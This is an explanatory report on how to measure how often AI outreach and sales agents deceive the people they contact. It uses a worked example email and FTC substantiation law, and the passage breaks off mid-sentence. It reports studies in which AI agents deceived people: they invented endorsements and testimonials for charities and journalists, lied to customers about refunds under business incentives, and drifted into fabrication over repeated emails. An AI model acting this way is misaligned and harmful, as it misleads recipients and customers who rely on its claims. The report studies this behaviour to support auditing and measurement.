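# Measuring how often automated outreach agents deceive the people they write to

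## What do outreach agents send, and what would a deception rate count?

An outreach agent is a system built on a language model that selects people to contact, then writes and sends them messages with little or no human review of each one. Companies use such agents to sell products, recruit staff, raise donations and pitch stories to journalists. Since nobody reads most of the messages before they go out, nobody knows how many contain something untrue.

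The deception rate is the share of claims, messages or recipients involving something false or misleading about a matter relevant to the recipient's decision. An auditor can read every message a company sent and still not know whether each recipient has the problem the message describes.

### From contact list to reply

An outreach agent starts with a contact list. HubSpot's help page *Set up and use the prospecting agent* describes a commercial product in which the operator chooses the kinds of company and the job roles to target. The software then watches those companies for "intent signals", such as news of a funding round or evidence that people there have been researching a relevant topic. The names come from the operator's customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of a company's dealings with customers, or from outside data sellers such as Apollo and ZoomInfo. Salesforce's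 training page *Build Better Lists with Prospecting Agent* lists company filings, earnings calls and job postings among the sources that salespeople search for the same purpose.

Next the agent gathers the operator's existing records on each person. HubSpot's agent reviews up to a year of form submissions, page views, calls, meetings, notes and email opens. It also needs a description of the product and the problems it solves, which the operator can write or have the software draft from the seller's website. Unless someone corrects that draft, the agent takes its product facts from the seller's own advertising.

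Many campaigns use a template, which is fixed text shared by many messages. The software inserts names, data or model-written sentences into it. HubSpot calls the slots for model-written text "smart blocks", and the operator can write a short prompt for each. The operator can also have the agent write the whole series of emails.

Salesforce's *Autonomous agents to scale your sales team* (2025), a setup guide for a rival agent, reproduces some of the model's default instructions. The model should treat the email as a warm introduction to someone who has already shown interest, refer to the company's earlier communication, and use phrases that suggest urgency. It should also use only the available data and ignore any instruction that depends on a blank field. These instructions can conflict when the record of earlier contact is empty. The model should then follow the rule about blank fields,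 but only testing can show whether it always does.

The guide's sample email, addressed to a hospital group, offers a "30% boost in client satisfaction" and claims significant results on operating cost per patient. The percentage apparently comes from a list of selling points the operator typed in. The prompt calls for a cost measure that suits the recipient's industry and job title, so an email could claim such results even if the seller has never achieved them.

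Operators of HubSpot's agent can approve each email or let the agent send without review. A customer quoted on HubSpot's product page switched to automatic sending once staff needed to edit only 3% of the drafts. That figure doesn't measure how many drafts contained errors, because an editor who knows nothing about the recipient will approve a false sentence about them as readily as a true one. HubSpot's agent can send emails from a human salesperson's own inbox, while Salesforce requires a separate address for its agent and by default adds a notice that an AI agent generated the email.

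If the recipient doesn't answer, the agent writes again, up to a limit the operator sets. Salesforce's agent drafts the follow-up as soon as the first email goes out and replaces that draft if the recipient replies. The agent answers questions about the product by searching files the company has uploaded, such as price sheets. It refers anything else to a human salesperson and stops writing to people who ask it to stop.

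Errors can enter at most of these steps. Forrester's *Agentic Prospecting*, a sceptical commentary from a market-research firm, argues that web visits and hiring notices show activity but rarely an intention to buy, that outside data often lag behind events, and that language models can distort facts about a company. It adds that much of what matters is known only to salespeople, so no agent can find it. Forrester gives no error counts for any of these problems.

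### One email and its claims

Consider an invented company, Rotamere, which sells scheduling software and has its agent send 2,000,000 emails in a month. Each is part fixed template and part model-written. One of them reads:

> Subject: Missed appointments at Harbour Dental
>
> Hi Dana,
>
> It was good to talk in Leeds in March. Congratulations on opening the second clinic! Your front desk still takes every booking by phone, which must be hard work across two sites.
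>
> Rotamere cuts missed appointments by 30%. From January, new rules will require every clinic to offer online booking.
>
> Could you spare ten minutes on Thursday?
>
> Sam Whitlock, Rotamere

A claim is a single statement, asserted or plainly implied in the message, that could be checked as true or false. This email contains six claims.

| Claim | Subject | Origin of the text | What would settle it |
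|---|---|---|---|
| Rotamere cuts missed appointments by 30% | The product | Template | The seller's trial data |
| A person called Sam Whitlock wrote the email (implied) | The sender's identity | Template | The seller's staff list and sending logs |
| Harbour Dental has opened a second clinic | The recipient | Model | Harbour Dental, perhaps its website |
| Its front desk takes every booking by phone | The recipient | Model | Harbour Dental |
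| Sam and Dana talked in Leeds in March | The past relationship | Model | Calendars, call notes, Dana's memory |
| New rules will require online booking from January | The outside world | Template | The published rules |

The greeting and the request for ten minutes contain no claims. "Must be hard work" is an opinion. In its policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), the US consumer-protection agency, says it generally won't pursue honest opinions or obvious exaggeration, but will act on an opinion that readers reasonably take as an implied statement of fact.

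Sorting claims by subject helps because each subject requires different records to check. One person with the trial data can check the 30% figure once for all two million emails. The claim about the front desk changes from email to email, and only people at the clinic reliably know whether it is true. The seller's logs can confirm a claim about a past meeting, but a missing entry is weak evidence that no meeting took place. It matters little if Dana later works out that she has never met Sam. The FTC has found deception where a salesperson misrepresented the purpose of a first contact, and it warns that a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

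### What the auditor cannot see

Suppose the auditor has all of Rotamere's emails and wants to know how many deceived someone. The auditor would need to check each claim against the facts, or ground truth, and much of that is missing.

The most obvious gap is in what the auditor knows about the recipient. Harbour Dental may have moved to online booking last autumn, after a data seller last looked at its website. Dana would know this, but the auditor would not, and quite possibly neither would Rotamere.

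What Dana came to believe is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that deception occurs only if someone holds a false belief as a result. By this definition, an email deceives no one if it sits unread in a spam folder, or if Dana reads it and doesn't believe it. An auditor using this definition would have to find out what hundreds of thousands of readers believed.

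The FTC avoids this problem by asking whether a statement is likely to mislead a person who acts reasonably, without requiring that it actually misled anyone. When a seller targets a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement, so it would judge a drug advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. The FTC (2016) restated the same test more than thirty years later. An auditor can often apply it to the text of a message without questioning the recipient, if the facts are available. But the resulting rate covers messages likely to mislead, including many that nobody opened.

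Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, show how much work it takes to define what an agent "knew". They define deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. They cannot observe directly what a model considers false, so they infer it from its answers to puzzles. Each puzzle lists which invented people can contact which others and gives rules for chaining contacts together. The model must then say whether one person can reach another.

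Wu and colleagues compute two scores. The "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that a model gets a long puzzle wrong while correctly answering a shorter, related question in the same conversation. The "deceptive intention" score measures whether the model's errors lean consistently towards one kind of answer. Neither score is enough alone, because a model that guesses at hard puzzles will also contradict itself, and a model with a fixed mistaken belief will also lean one way. Wu and colleagues treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception. For most of the 16 models they tested, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder.

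An auditor probably could not do the same with a folder of sent emails. The puzzles have provably right answers, and the researchers could give each model a thousand of them. There is only one email to Dana, and the auditor has no right answer to check it against. Also, a marketer wrote the email's template, a data seller supplied the entry about phone bookings, and the model turned that entry into a sentence. Even a perfect reading of the model's beliefs would leave out what the marketer and the data seller knew.

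### False, unsupported, misleading, lying

A false claim is one that does not match the facts, regardless of who made it or why. An unsupported claim is one that has no support in the evidence file, which consists of the records the sender held when the message went out: product facts, customer records, scraped pages and their dates. An unsupported claim may still be true, so counting unsupported claims is different from counting false ones. A contradicted claim is one that the evidence file or another reliable record shows to be false.

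A misleading claim is literally true but leads an ordinary reader to a false belief that matters to the decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention her date with Valentino the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Rotamere's 30% could mislead similarly if it came from the best-performing of the forty clinics in a trial.

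On the traditional definition, a liar states something he believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement can still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure that the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. A person who repeats a falsehood in good faith does not lie. A count of lies would therefore include some true statements and exclude false ones that came from an old database and that everyone involved believed.

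The sentence about Leeds could fall under any of these headings. If the call notes record a talk with Dana but the talk was actually with a different Dana, the claim is false even though the file supports it. If there is no note, the claim is unsupported but may be true, since salespeople forget to log things. If Sam and Dana only exchanged a few words in a coffee queue, "good to talk" is misleading. And if a manager at Rotamere had told the model to mention a meeting in every email, knowing that most recipients had never met Sam and intending them to believe it, the manager would have lied to those recipients. The traditional definition of lying allows for lying to a whole mailing list through a machine.

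The deception rate does not require proof of intent, because it measures what recipients are exposed to. Dana may sign the same contract whether the false sentence came from malice, old data or a model's invention. Some people will object to the name, since many philosophers keep "deceive" for intentional acts and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, with or without intent. The objection is fair as far as blame goes, and a company that bought an outdated record in good faith may well resent the stronger word. The FTC's test for deception has no separate requirement of intent either. Under that test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable reader on a "material" point, meaning one likely to affect the reader's choice or conduct. Intent can be evidence, though, because the agency presumes that a claim was material if the seller knew it was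 false.

Materiality also keeps trivial errors out of the rate. A wrong street number for Harbour Dental is unlikely to change what Dana does, but an invented meeting might well get her to answer.

### Per claim, per message, per recipient

A deception rate also needs a unit, such as the claim or the email, and the choice can change the result many times over. Rotamere's 2,000,000 emails contain six claims each, or 12,000,000 in total. Suppose that 1% of the claims, or 120,000, are false about something that matters. If each claim's chance of being false is independent of the others, the chance that an email contains no such claim is 0.99 to the sixth power, or about 0.941. So about 5.9% of emails contain at least one.

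Follow-ups raise the figure again when it is counted per recipient. If each person gets four emails, Rotamere has written to 500,000 people and made 24 claims to each. The chance that all 24 are true is about 0.786, so about 21% of recipients receive at least one false claim.

This answer assumes that false claims occur independently of one another, and it changes if they don't. The same 120,000 false claims could be concentrated in a few emails to a few people or spread as thinly as possible.

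| Unit | Number in the campaign | Errors bunched together | Errors independent | Errors spread thinly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 12,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Messages | 2,000,000 | 1% | 5.9% | 6% |
| Recipients | 500,000 | 1% | 21% | 24% |

In practice, false claims are likely to bunch together, since a mistaken CRM entry about a meeting in Leeds may turn up in all four emails to the same person. But if the template's 30% figure is false, it is false in every email that carries it, so that one sentence makes about 17% of all claims false and every recipient gets a false claim.

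Another weakness of the rate per claim is that it depends on how the auditor divides the text into claims. "It was good to talk in Leeds in March" could count as one claim or as three (that they talked, that it was in Leeds, that it was in March). A sender can also lower the rate by adding true claims, without correcting any false ones. If Rotamere added six true remarks about Dana's home town to each email, it would halve its rate per claim without changing its rate per message.

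## What has been found when researchers looked at what agents tell people?

No company appears to have published a deception rate for an outreach campaign, whether per claim, per message or per recipient. The closest evidence comes from one batch of real emails, a handful of laboratory experiments and a chat agent on shopping websites. The rates range from zero to more than half, probably in large part because the researchers counted different things and asked the agents to do different tasks.

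### Emails to charities and games journalists

The evidence closest to real outreach comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which language models from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each model has its own computer with internet access, and all of them share a group chat. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky reviewed about 300 emails that four of Anthropic's Claude models tried to send to NGOs and games journalists over two weeks in late 2025. Most contained factual errors or inventions. The models had also made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

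The emails to NGOs show how one misreading can spread. The models' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking which benefits people may be eligible for, and all four models wrote to NGOs to promote it. Only Heifer International answered. One of its representatives replied to Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down.

Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer's polite refusal showed that the charity had read about the tool and reviewed it. It told the other models that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this amounted to "social proof". The other models repeated and embellished this idea over tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when a different model in the Village had done so. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully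 adopted the tool. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 eventually called the tool "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Opus 4.1 had received one of the two refusals itself. Its memory file, which went into all of its prompts, contained both that refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' written reasoning and declined to call the emails lies. A count of proven lies would therefore have been zero, even though most of the emails contained something false.

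The models also made false claims in the second batch of emails, this time without a misreading to prompt them. They had built a daily puzzle game and were pitching it to journalists and podcast hosts. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up, and Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed it. Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. Most of the models were accurate at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails. Commercial agents that remember earlier emails might drift in the same way, and checking only the first few emails would then miss the problem.

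Two models from other companies sent far fewer emails. OpenAI's GPT-5 sent seven, which included the same kind of false statements about Heifer and the same invented endorsements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, and Tekofsky judged them all truthful. Samples this small are weak evidence for ranking the models, because an agent that put a falsehood in a third of its emails would still write seven truthful ones in a row about 6% of the time.

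Tekofsky also gives no count more exact than "most" and no rules for deciding what counted as an error, so a wrong date may have counted as much as an invented endorsement. The 300 emails are far from 300 independent trials, since many of the errors came from one model misreading one reply.

Tekofsky knew that the endorsement was false from reading Heifer's replies and the models' memory files, a kind of access that most audits lack. Someone who saw only the email to GiveDirectly could not have known.

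TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that a phone agent from 11x, a company that sells automated sales agents, had made a similar claim, naming a customer that 11x did not have. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but claims about named customers are among the easier ones to audit, because the auditor can ask the customer.

### Sales pitches and simulated buyers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to sell better also makes it misrepresent products more often. The study used two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received the description of an electronics product listed on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph sales pitch, with instructions to stay true to the description.

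During training, the model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated buyers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all the buyers, using short character sketches (one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most buyers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the buyers' comments on each pitch.

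El and Zou tested the results on 1,024 products that the models had not seen in training. They used a judge, which is a language model that labels messages or claims in place of a human reviewer. The judge, GPT-4o, flagged these shares of the pitches as misrepresentation:

| Model | Before training | Trained on preferred pitches | Trained on buyers' comments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
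| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. These figures are averages over three runs of the judge. In two of those runs, the Llama model scored 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other run.

Qwen's increase in product misrepresentation, from 0.91% to 1.43%, looks more reliable because every run after training gave a higher rate than any run before it. However, the trained model made almost no extra sales, winning only 50.08% of its contests against the untrained version.

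The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with buyers described only by traits such as age, sex and income. Across both sets of buyers, the trained model misrepresented more often than its untrained version in all eight comparisons. The highest rate was 3.58%.

El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The training made the pitches more appealing, but El and Zou did not test whether false details were part of the appeal.

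The judge was asked whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice, not whether the pitch matched the product description. A pitch that gets a product's battery life wrong does not clearly fit that wording, so the judge may have let some false claims through.

One of the paper's examples shows a different difficulty. A trained model wrote that a protective case for a watch was made of silicone, which El and Zou call a clear misrepresentation. But the product description doesn't mention the material, so the claim is unsupported, though it could be true.

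Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 18 of the 20 sales pitches that El and Zou had them check. But the judge passed almost all of the pitches in the study, so even a small share of misses among those would change the low measured rates considerably. If the judge missed a misrepresentation in 1% of the pitches it passed, the Llama model's rate before training would be about 3.3% instead of 2.3%.

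### When the agent knows the right answer

A false statement in either of these studies could have come from confusion. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test designed to rule that out. A team from the University of Notre Dame and three other US universities wrote 112 customer-service cases in eight areas, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In 64 of them, a law or a published company policy entitles the customer to what they ask for. In the other 48, the company is right to refuse.

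The team first asks a model what a customer is owed, with no customer present and nothing at stake. If the model gets this wrong, the case doesn't count towards its deception rate. The same model then handles a simulated customer's request on the company's behalf. It can look up the customer's record and the policy, send messages, and grant or refuse the request.

Each case runs under three sets of instructions. In the honest version, the agent is told to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. In the incentive version, a private note gives it a business reason to refuse. In the third version, it is told to deny what the customer is owed and invent an explanation. A judge, GPT-5.1, then reads the conversation, and the team counts a lie only if the judge can quote a false statement the agent made.

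For nine of the 18 models, the table gives the share of eligible cases in which each model lied. The last two columns are for customers with moderate trust in the agent, and the honest column averages over three levels of trust.

| Model | Honest instructions | Business incentive | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 37.0% |
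| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 23.4% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5% | 37.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.6% | 43.8% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 52.2% | 85.9% |

Averaged over the 18 models, the agents lied in about a quarter of eligible cases when given the incentive and in about 69% when told to deceive. Each figure in the last two columns comes from at most 64 conversations, so Opus 4.8's 1.6% represents a single lie. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

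MiniMax-M2.7 lied in most cases when told to, but rarely when it had a reason to lie and no instruction to do so. A company that tests only whether a model will follow dishonest instructions would learn little about how often the model deceives people unprompted.

The agents were under more pressure than the word "incentive" suggests. In the private note for the refund cases, paying cash to a customer who is closing an account counts as a serious failure, which the agent must avoid "by any means available". The note never mentions lying, but the customer is entitled to the money, so almost the only honest way to follow the order is to persuade them to accept something else. An ordinary sales prompt may put much less pressure on the model.

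The knowledge check also covers only what the customer is owed. If an agent offered the refund but invented a fee, the test would count that as a lie without checking whether the model knew there was no fee. The team therefore recalculated the rate for the 15 models whose conversations it had kept, counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed. The rate under the incentive fell from 21.9% to 14.7%.

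KnownLieBench also measures how often the customer notices the lies. GPT-4o-mini plays the customer and can look up the policy and its own record. With the 11 models that lied most, customers who started out distrustful caught 72% of the lies told under the incentive, while those who started out trusting caught 32%. The agents lied to both groups at about the same rate.

The difference between 72% and 32% partly reflects how the team wrote the customers. In the refund cases, the instructions describe the trusting customer as someone who accepts any plausible reason, and the distrustful one as someone who tends to check. The team warns against reading the results as estimates of how humans behave. But even the distrustful customers, who could look up the policy mid-conversation, missed more than a quarter of the lies. Someone who gets a cold email usually has no such record. Dana, at Harbour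 Dental, would notice a false statement about her own front desk, but she can't look up Rotamere's trial data.

### A vendor's own figure

One company has published a rate from live conversations with customers, though not from outreach. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on Javo, a sales agent that chats with visitors to shopping, travel and service websites. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo. From May to September 2026, the study randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo, or an agent built on a leading general-purpose model. On 20 of the sites, a further group saw the site's usual chat with human staff.

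Javo made unsupported claims in 0.15% of the audited turns, where a turn is one message in a conversation, compared with 0.56% for the general-purpose model. If errors occur independently, a conversation in which the agent sends five messages would have about a 0.7% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim with Javo, and 2.8% with the general-purpose model.

The set-up helps to explain these low rates. Both agents could search the site's catalogue, prices and policies, which the system refreshed every 24 hours. Before a visitor saw a message, a filter compared any prices, discounts and policy statements in it with the site's data. Javo's training also included examples that taught it not to make claims absent from the catalogue.

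The task was also easier. A visitor to a furniture shop's website has already shown some interest and asks about the sofas, so the agent has no need to mention a conversation in Leeds or guess how the visitor's business takes bookings. The figures come from a company with an obvious interest in them. They may be accurate for website chat, but they are weak evidence about cold emails. Vendors of outreach agents haven't published even this much.

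### Why "most" and "1 to 3%" can both be right

Tekofsky found errors in most of the Village's emails, while El and Zou found misrepresentation in 1 to 3% of sales pitches. These results don't conflict, because the studies measured different things.

| Source | What the agent wrote | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tekofsky | Emails promoting a new tool and a game | Any factual error or invention | "Majority" of about 300 emails |
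| El and Zou | One paragraph from a product description | Conduct a judge considered unfair or deceptive | 0.9% to 3.6% of pitches |
| KnownLieBench | Replies to a customer who is owed something | A false claim that the judge could quote | 0% to 54% of cases under an incentive |
| Tannenbaum | Answers to website visitors | Unsupported claims | 0.15% and 0.56% of turns |

The agents' tasks gave them very different reasons to make things up. El and Zou's models were given a product description and could write a decent pitch by rephrasing it. The Village's models were promoting a tool that nobody had adopted. An email that said so would not have been very persuasive, and the models had no real endorsements or user numbers to cite instead.

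Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found direct evidence that deception depends on the task. In their sales test, a model plays a seller who has a record of the product's true features and known defects. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a fixed rule compares each answer with the record and marks it accurate, misleading or false. The researchers varied the quality of the product, the reward for a sale, and whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation. Across six models, product quality had by far the largest effect, more than three times that of the instructions, and the reward had the smallest. The effect of quality makes sense, since honest answers lose the sale only when the product is defective.

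The researchers also ranked the six models by how often they manipulated others in each of five tasks. The rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The most manipulative model in a debate task was the least manipulative in the sales task. Correlations based on six models are rough, but these give little reason to think that a model's score on KnownLieBench would predict the honesty of its sales emails. Claude Opus 4.8, a later version of the model that announced Heifer's global deployment, did very well on that test. It may well be more honest than its predecessor, but nobody has shown this for unsolicited emails.

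Researchers know less about how agents respond to commercial pressure that comes from events rather than from a prompt. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports on a simulated market in which agents trade with one another. Agents with falling revenue were not detectably more likely to send misleading or otherwise improper messages, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether falling revenue has an effect. It is compatible with the odds of such a message falling by almost three quarters or more than doubling.

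Telling agents to be honest reduces deception but doesn't eliminate it. El and Zou's models misrepresented some products even though they were told to stay true to the description. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), which tests models in simulated sales conversations, found that agents occasionally offered discounts that weren't in their scripts, despite instructions to keep to them, but it gives no rate.

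The reviewers also had different evidence. Tekofsky could compare an email with the refusal behind it. El and Zou's judge had only a product description and a pitch, which could not show whether a detail missing from the description was true. The same judge might have accepted many of the claims about Heifer if it had been given only the Village's outgoing emails, because a charity could plausibly endorse a benefits tool.

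This makes it risky to apply a rate from one of these studies to a real campaign. The lowest rate in El and Zou's experiment would mean that about 18,000 of Rotamere's 2,000,000 emails contain a misrepresentation, while Tekofsky's "majority" would mean that more than a million do. Rotamere's email to Dana contains both kinds of claim. The 30% reduction in missed appointments is a product claim that the model only has to copy, much like those in El and Zou's pitches. The talk in Leeds is closer to the Heifer endorsement, since it would help the sale and the agent may have no record that it happened.

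## Can an auditor count unsupported claims instead of false ones?

An auditor who can't tell whether a claim was true can still check whether the sender had any support for it. Unlike Dana, the auditor doesn't know how her front desk takes bookings. But the auditor can find out what Rotamere had on file about Harbour Dental when it sent the email, because Rotamere holds those records.

American regulators have judged product advertising in much this way for over fifty years. Counting unsupported claims gives the auditor a range for the share of false claims rather than a deception rate, because some unsupported claims are true and some supported ones are false. The range is often wide, but a small amount of further checking can narrow it considerably.

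### The reasonable-basis rule

The rule comes from a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment that Pfizer had advertised as one that "anesthetizes nerves" in sunburned skin. Armstrong explains in *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* that the FTC's complaint alleged the advertising wrongly implied that Pfizer had well-controlled scientific tests to support this claim. The complaint did not dispute the truth of the claim itself.

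The FTC's commissioners decided that Pfizer didn't need tests of that kind and dismissed the complaint. But according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, they also announced a general rule that a seller who makes a product claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law, even if the claim turns out to be true.

The commissioners' main reason was that a manufacturer can confirm a claim about its product far more cheaply than its customers can. A customer who has to buy the product to find out is taking what the decision called an "economic gamble". Hobbs (2004), in *Antitrust and Consumer Protection*, quotes another reason, that unsupported claims also hurt competitors who are trying to win customers on price or quality. Hobbs, who was advising the FTC's chairman at the time and helped draft the decision, later credited it with shifting the burden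 of proof in false advertising cases.

The argument about cost applies well to mass email, where the alternative to one check by Rotamere is 500,000 checks by its recipients.

The FTC's policy statement (1984) requires a firm to have evidence for its claims, both express and implied, before it publishes them, and to have actually relied on that evidence. If an advertisement includes a phrase like "tests prove", the firm needs the tests. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Evidence that turns up later doesn't excuse the firm, although the agency may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

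The FTC still enforces the rule, including against AI companies. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. An FTC official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such a product works unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence.

The FTC's policy statement concerns claims about "the item or service advertised", so it covers the 30% figure but doesn't plainly cover Dana's front desk or the talk in Leeds. An auditor can use the FTC's method to check those claims for support, but can't conclude that each unsupported sentence broke the substantiation rule.

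US courts also distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. *The “Prior Substantiation” Doctrine*, a 2011 article by Rosenfeld and Blynn written from the defendants' side, describes several cases in which customers sued over advertising that allegedly lacked evidence. In a case about a Bayer vitamin sold for weight control, the court refused to treat a lack of support as proof of falsehood. In another, about Nestlé fruit juice, the court held that the government can sue over unsupported claims but a private plaintiff cannot. An auditor who reports unsupported claims as false makes an inference that these courts rejected.

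### Freezing the file and labelling the claims

The auditor needs the evidence file as it stood when the message went out, because Rotamere's records change as salespeople edit CRM entries and data sellers send updates. Suppose Dana replies that she has never met Sam, and a salesperson adds this to her record. An auditor who looked at the record a month later might conclude that Rotamere knew the claim was false when it sent the email. If someone fills in a missing call note after a complaint, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the claim was supported when the email was sent.

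So the sender should save a copy at sending time, together with the template and the instructions given to the model. To prove that nobody has altered the copy, the sender can give an outside party its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that would change if the file did.

Some vendors suggest keeping a smaller record for each claim. Vibe Prospecting's *Your AI Outreach Agent Is Making Up Facts. Ask for Receipts* (2026) proposes a "receipt" with four fields: the fact, its source, the time the agent retrieved it and the check it passed. The idea is sound, though the company sells the kind of data that would fill these fields. With receipts, an auditor could go straight to the record behind a sentence instead of searching the whole file.

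The auditor then looks for a record that matches each claim. The record must concern the right person or company, which is not always easy to identify. Vibe Prospecting gives the example of an agent that must choose among eleven companies called Northwind. If it picks the wrong one, every fact that follows is about another company. The record must also cover the whole claim. A job advertisement for one receptionist supports "you are hiring a receptionist" but not "your team is growing fast". Finally, the record must be recent enough that the fact probably still holds.

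If a record passes these checks, the claim is supported. Otherwise it is contradicted or unsupported, depending on whether any reliable record shows it to be false. The email to Dana might come out like this:

| Claim | What the auditor finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rotamere cuts missed appointments by 30% | A trial report with this figure | Supported |
| Sam Whitlock wrote the email | Logs showing that the agent wrote it and nobody reviewed it | Contradicted |
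| Harbour Dental has opened a second clinic | A local news page from the month before | Supported |
| Its front desk takes every booking by phone | A data seller's entry, 14 months old | Depends on the age limit |
| Sam and Dana talked in Leeds in March | No calendar entry or call note | Unsupported |
| New rules will require online booking from January | Nothing in the file, but the published rules cover only hospitals | Contradicted |

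The new rules are public, so the auditor can look them up even though Rotamere never did. Checking them is worth an hour's work because the sentence appears in two million emails.

Whether the claim about phone bookings counts as unsupported depends on how old the auditor allows evidence to be. In its sample settings, Vibe Prospecting treats job postings as expired after 7 days, hiring news after 30 and funding news after 45. It offers no evidence for these numbers, but a 14-month-old entry would be too old under any similar limit, and the claim would be unsupported.

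Lawyers have had the same trouble with the FTC's rule. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* complained that an advertiser could weigh all the factors carefully and the agency could still reach the opposite result from the same factors. Beales, Muris and Pitofsky (2012) defend this flexibility in *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors*, arguing that the FTC sets the level of evidence by comparing the harm of letting false claims through with the harm of blocking true ones. An auditor could reasonably demand more evidence for a claim about new legal duties than for one about a second clinic, since the first might lead a clinic to buy software it doesn't need. But the auditor should set these standards before labelling anything and publish them with the results, because otherwise nobody can compare two audits.

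### From three labels to a range

The auditor needs to label Rotamere's three template claims only once. That leaves about 6,000,000 claims that the model wrote. People can't label all of those, and a language model that labeled them would make errors. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 of them at random and finds that 700 are supported, 40 are contradicted and 260 are unsupported.

If the supported claims are all true and the contradicted ones are all false, only the 260 unsupported claims are uncertain. An auditor who has only the labels can then conclude that the share of false claims is between 4% (40 in 1,000), if all 260 are true, and 30% (300 in 1,000), if all 260 are false.

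The auditor then picks 100 of the 260 unsupported claims at random and tries to find out whether each is true, for instance by searching public records, asking Rotamere's salespeople or telephoning the recipient. This takes a few weeks for 100 claims, though it would be impractical for millions. If 20 of the 100 are false and the same share holds for the rest, about 52 of the 260 are false.

| Label | Claims | Fewest false | Most false | Estimate after follow-up |
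|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicted | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Unsupported | 260 | 0 | 260 | 52 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 300 (30%) | 92 (9.2%) |

The two samples give a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true figure for the model-written claims is probably between 7% and 12%. That range is much narrower than 4% to 30%, and it took only a hundred investigations. The auditor must choose the hundred claims at random, because investigators who picked the most suspicious claims would probably find more than 20 false ones, and those who picked the easiest to check might find fewer.

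Some of the investigations will fail, because Dana may not answer the phone. Suppose 20 of the 100 unsupported claims are false, 65 are true and the auditor can't settle the other 15. Then between 20% and 35% of the unsupported claims are false, and the estimate for all claims ranges from 9.2% to 13.1%, before allowing for chance. Leaving out the 15 unsettled claims would hide this uncertainty. The auditor also shouldn't assume that they are false as often as the settled ones, since someone who received an email full of made-up claims may be less willing to take a call about it.

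The assumption about supported claims matters even more, because there are so many of them. If 5% of the 700 are false, that adds 35 false claims, and the estimate rises from 9.2% to 12.7%. The auditor should therefore investigate a random sample of the supported claims too. The full calculation is

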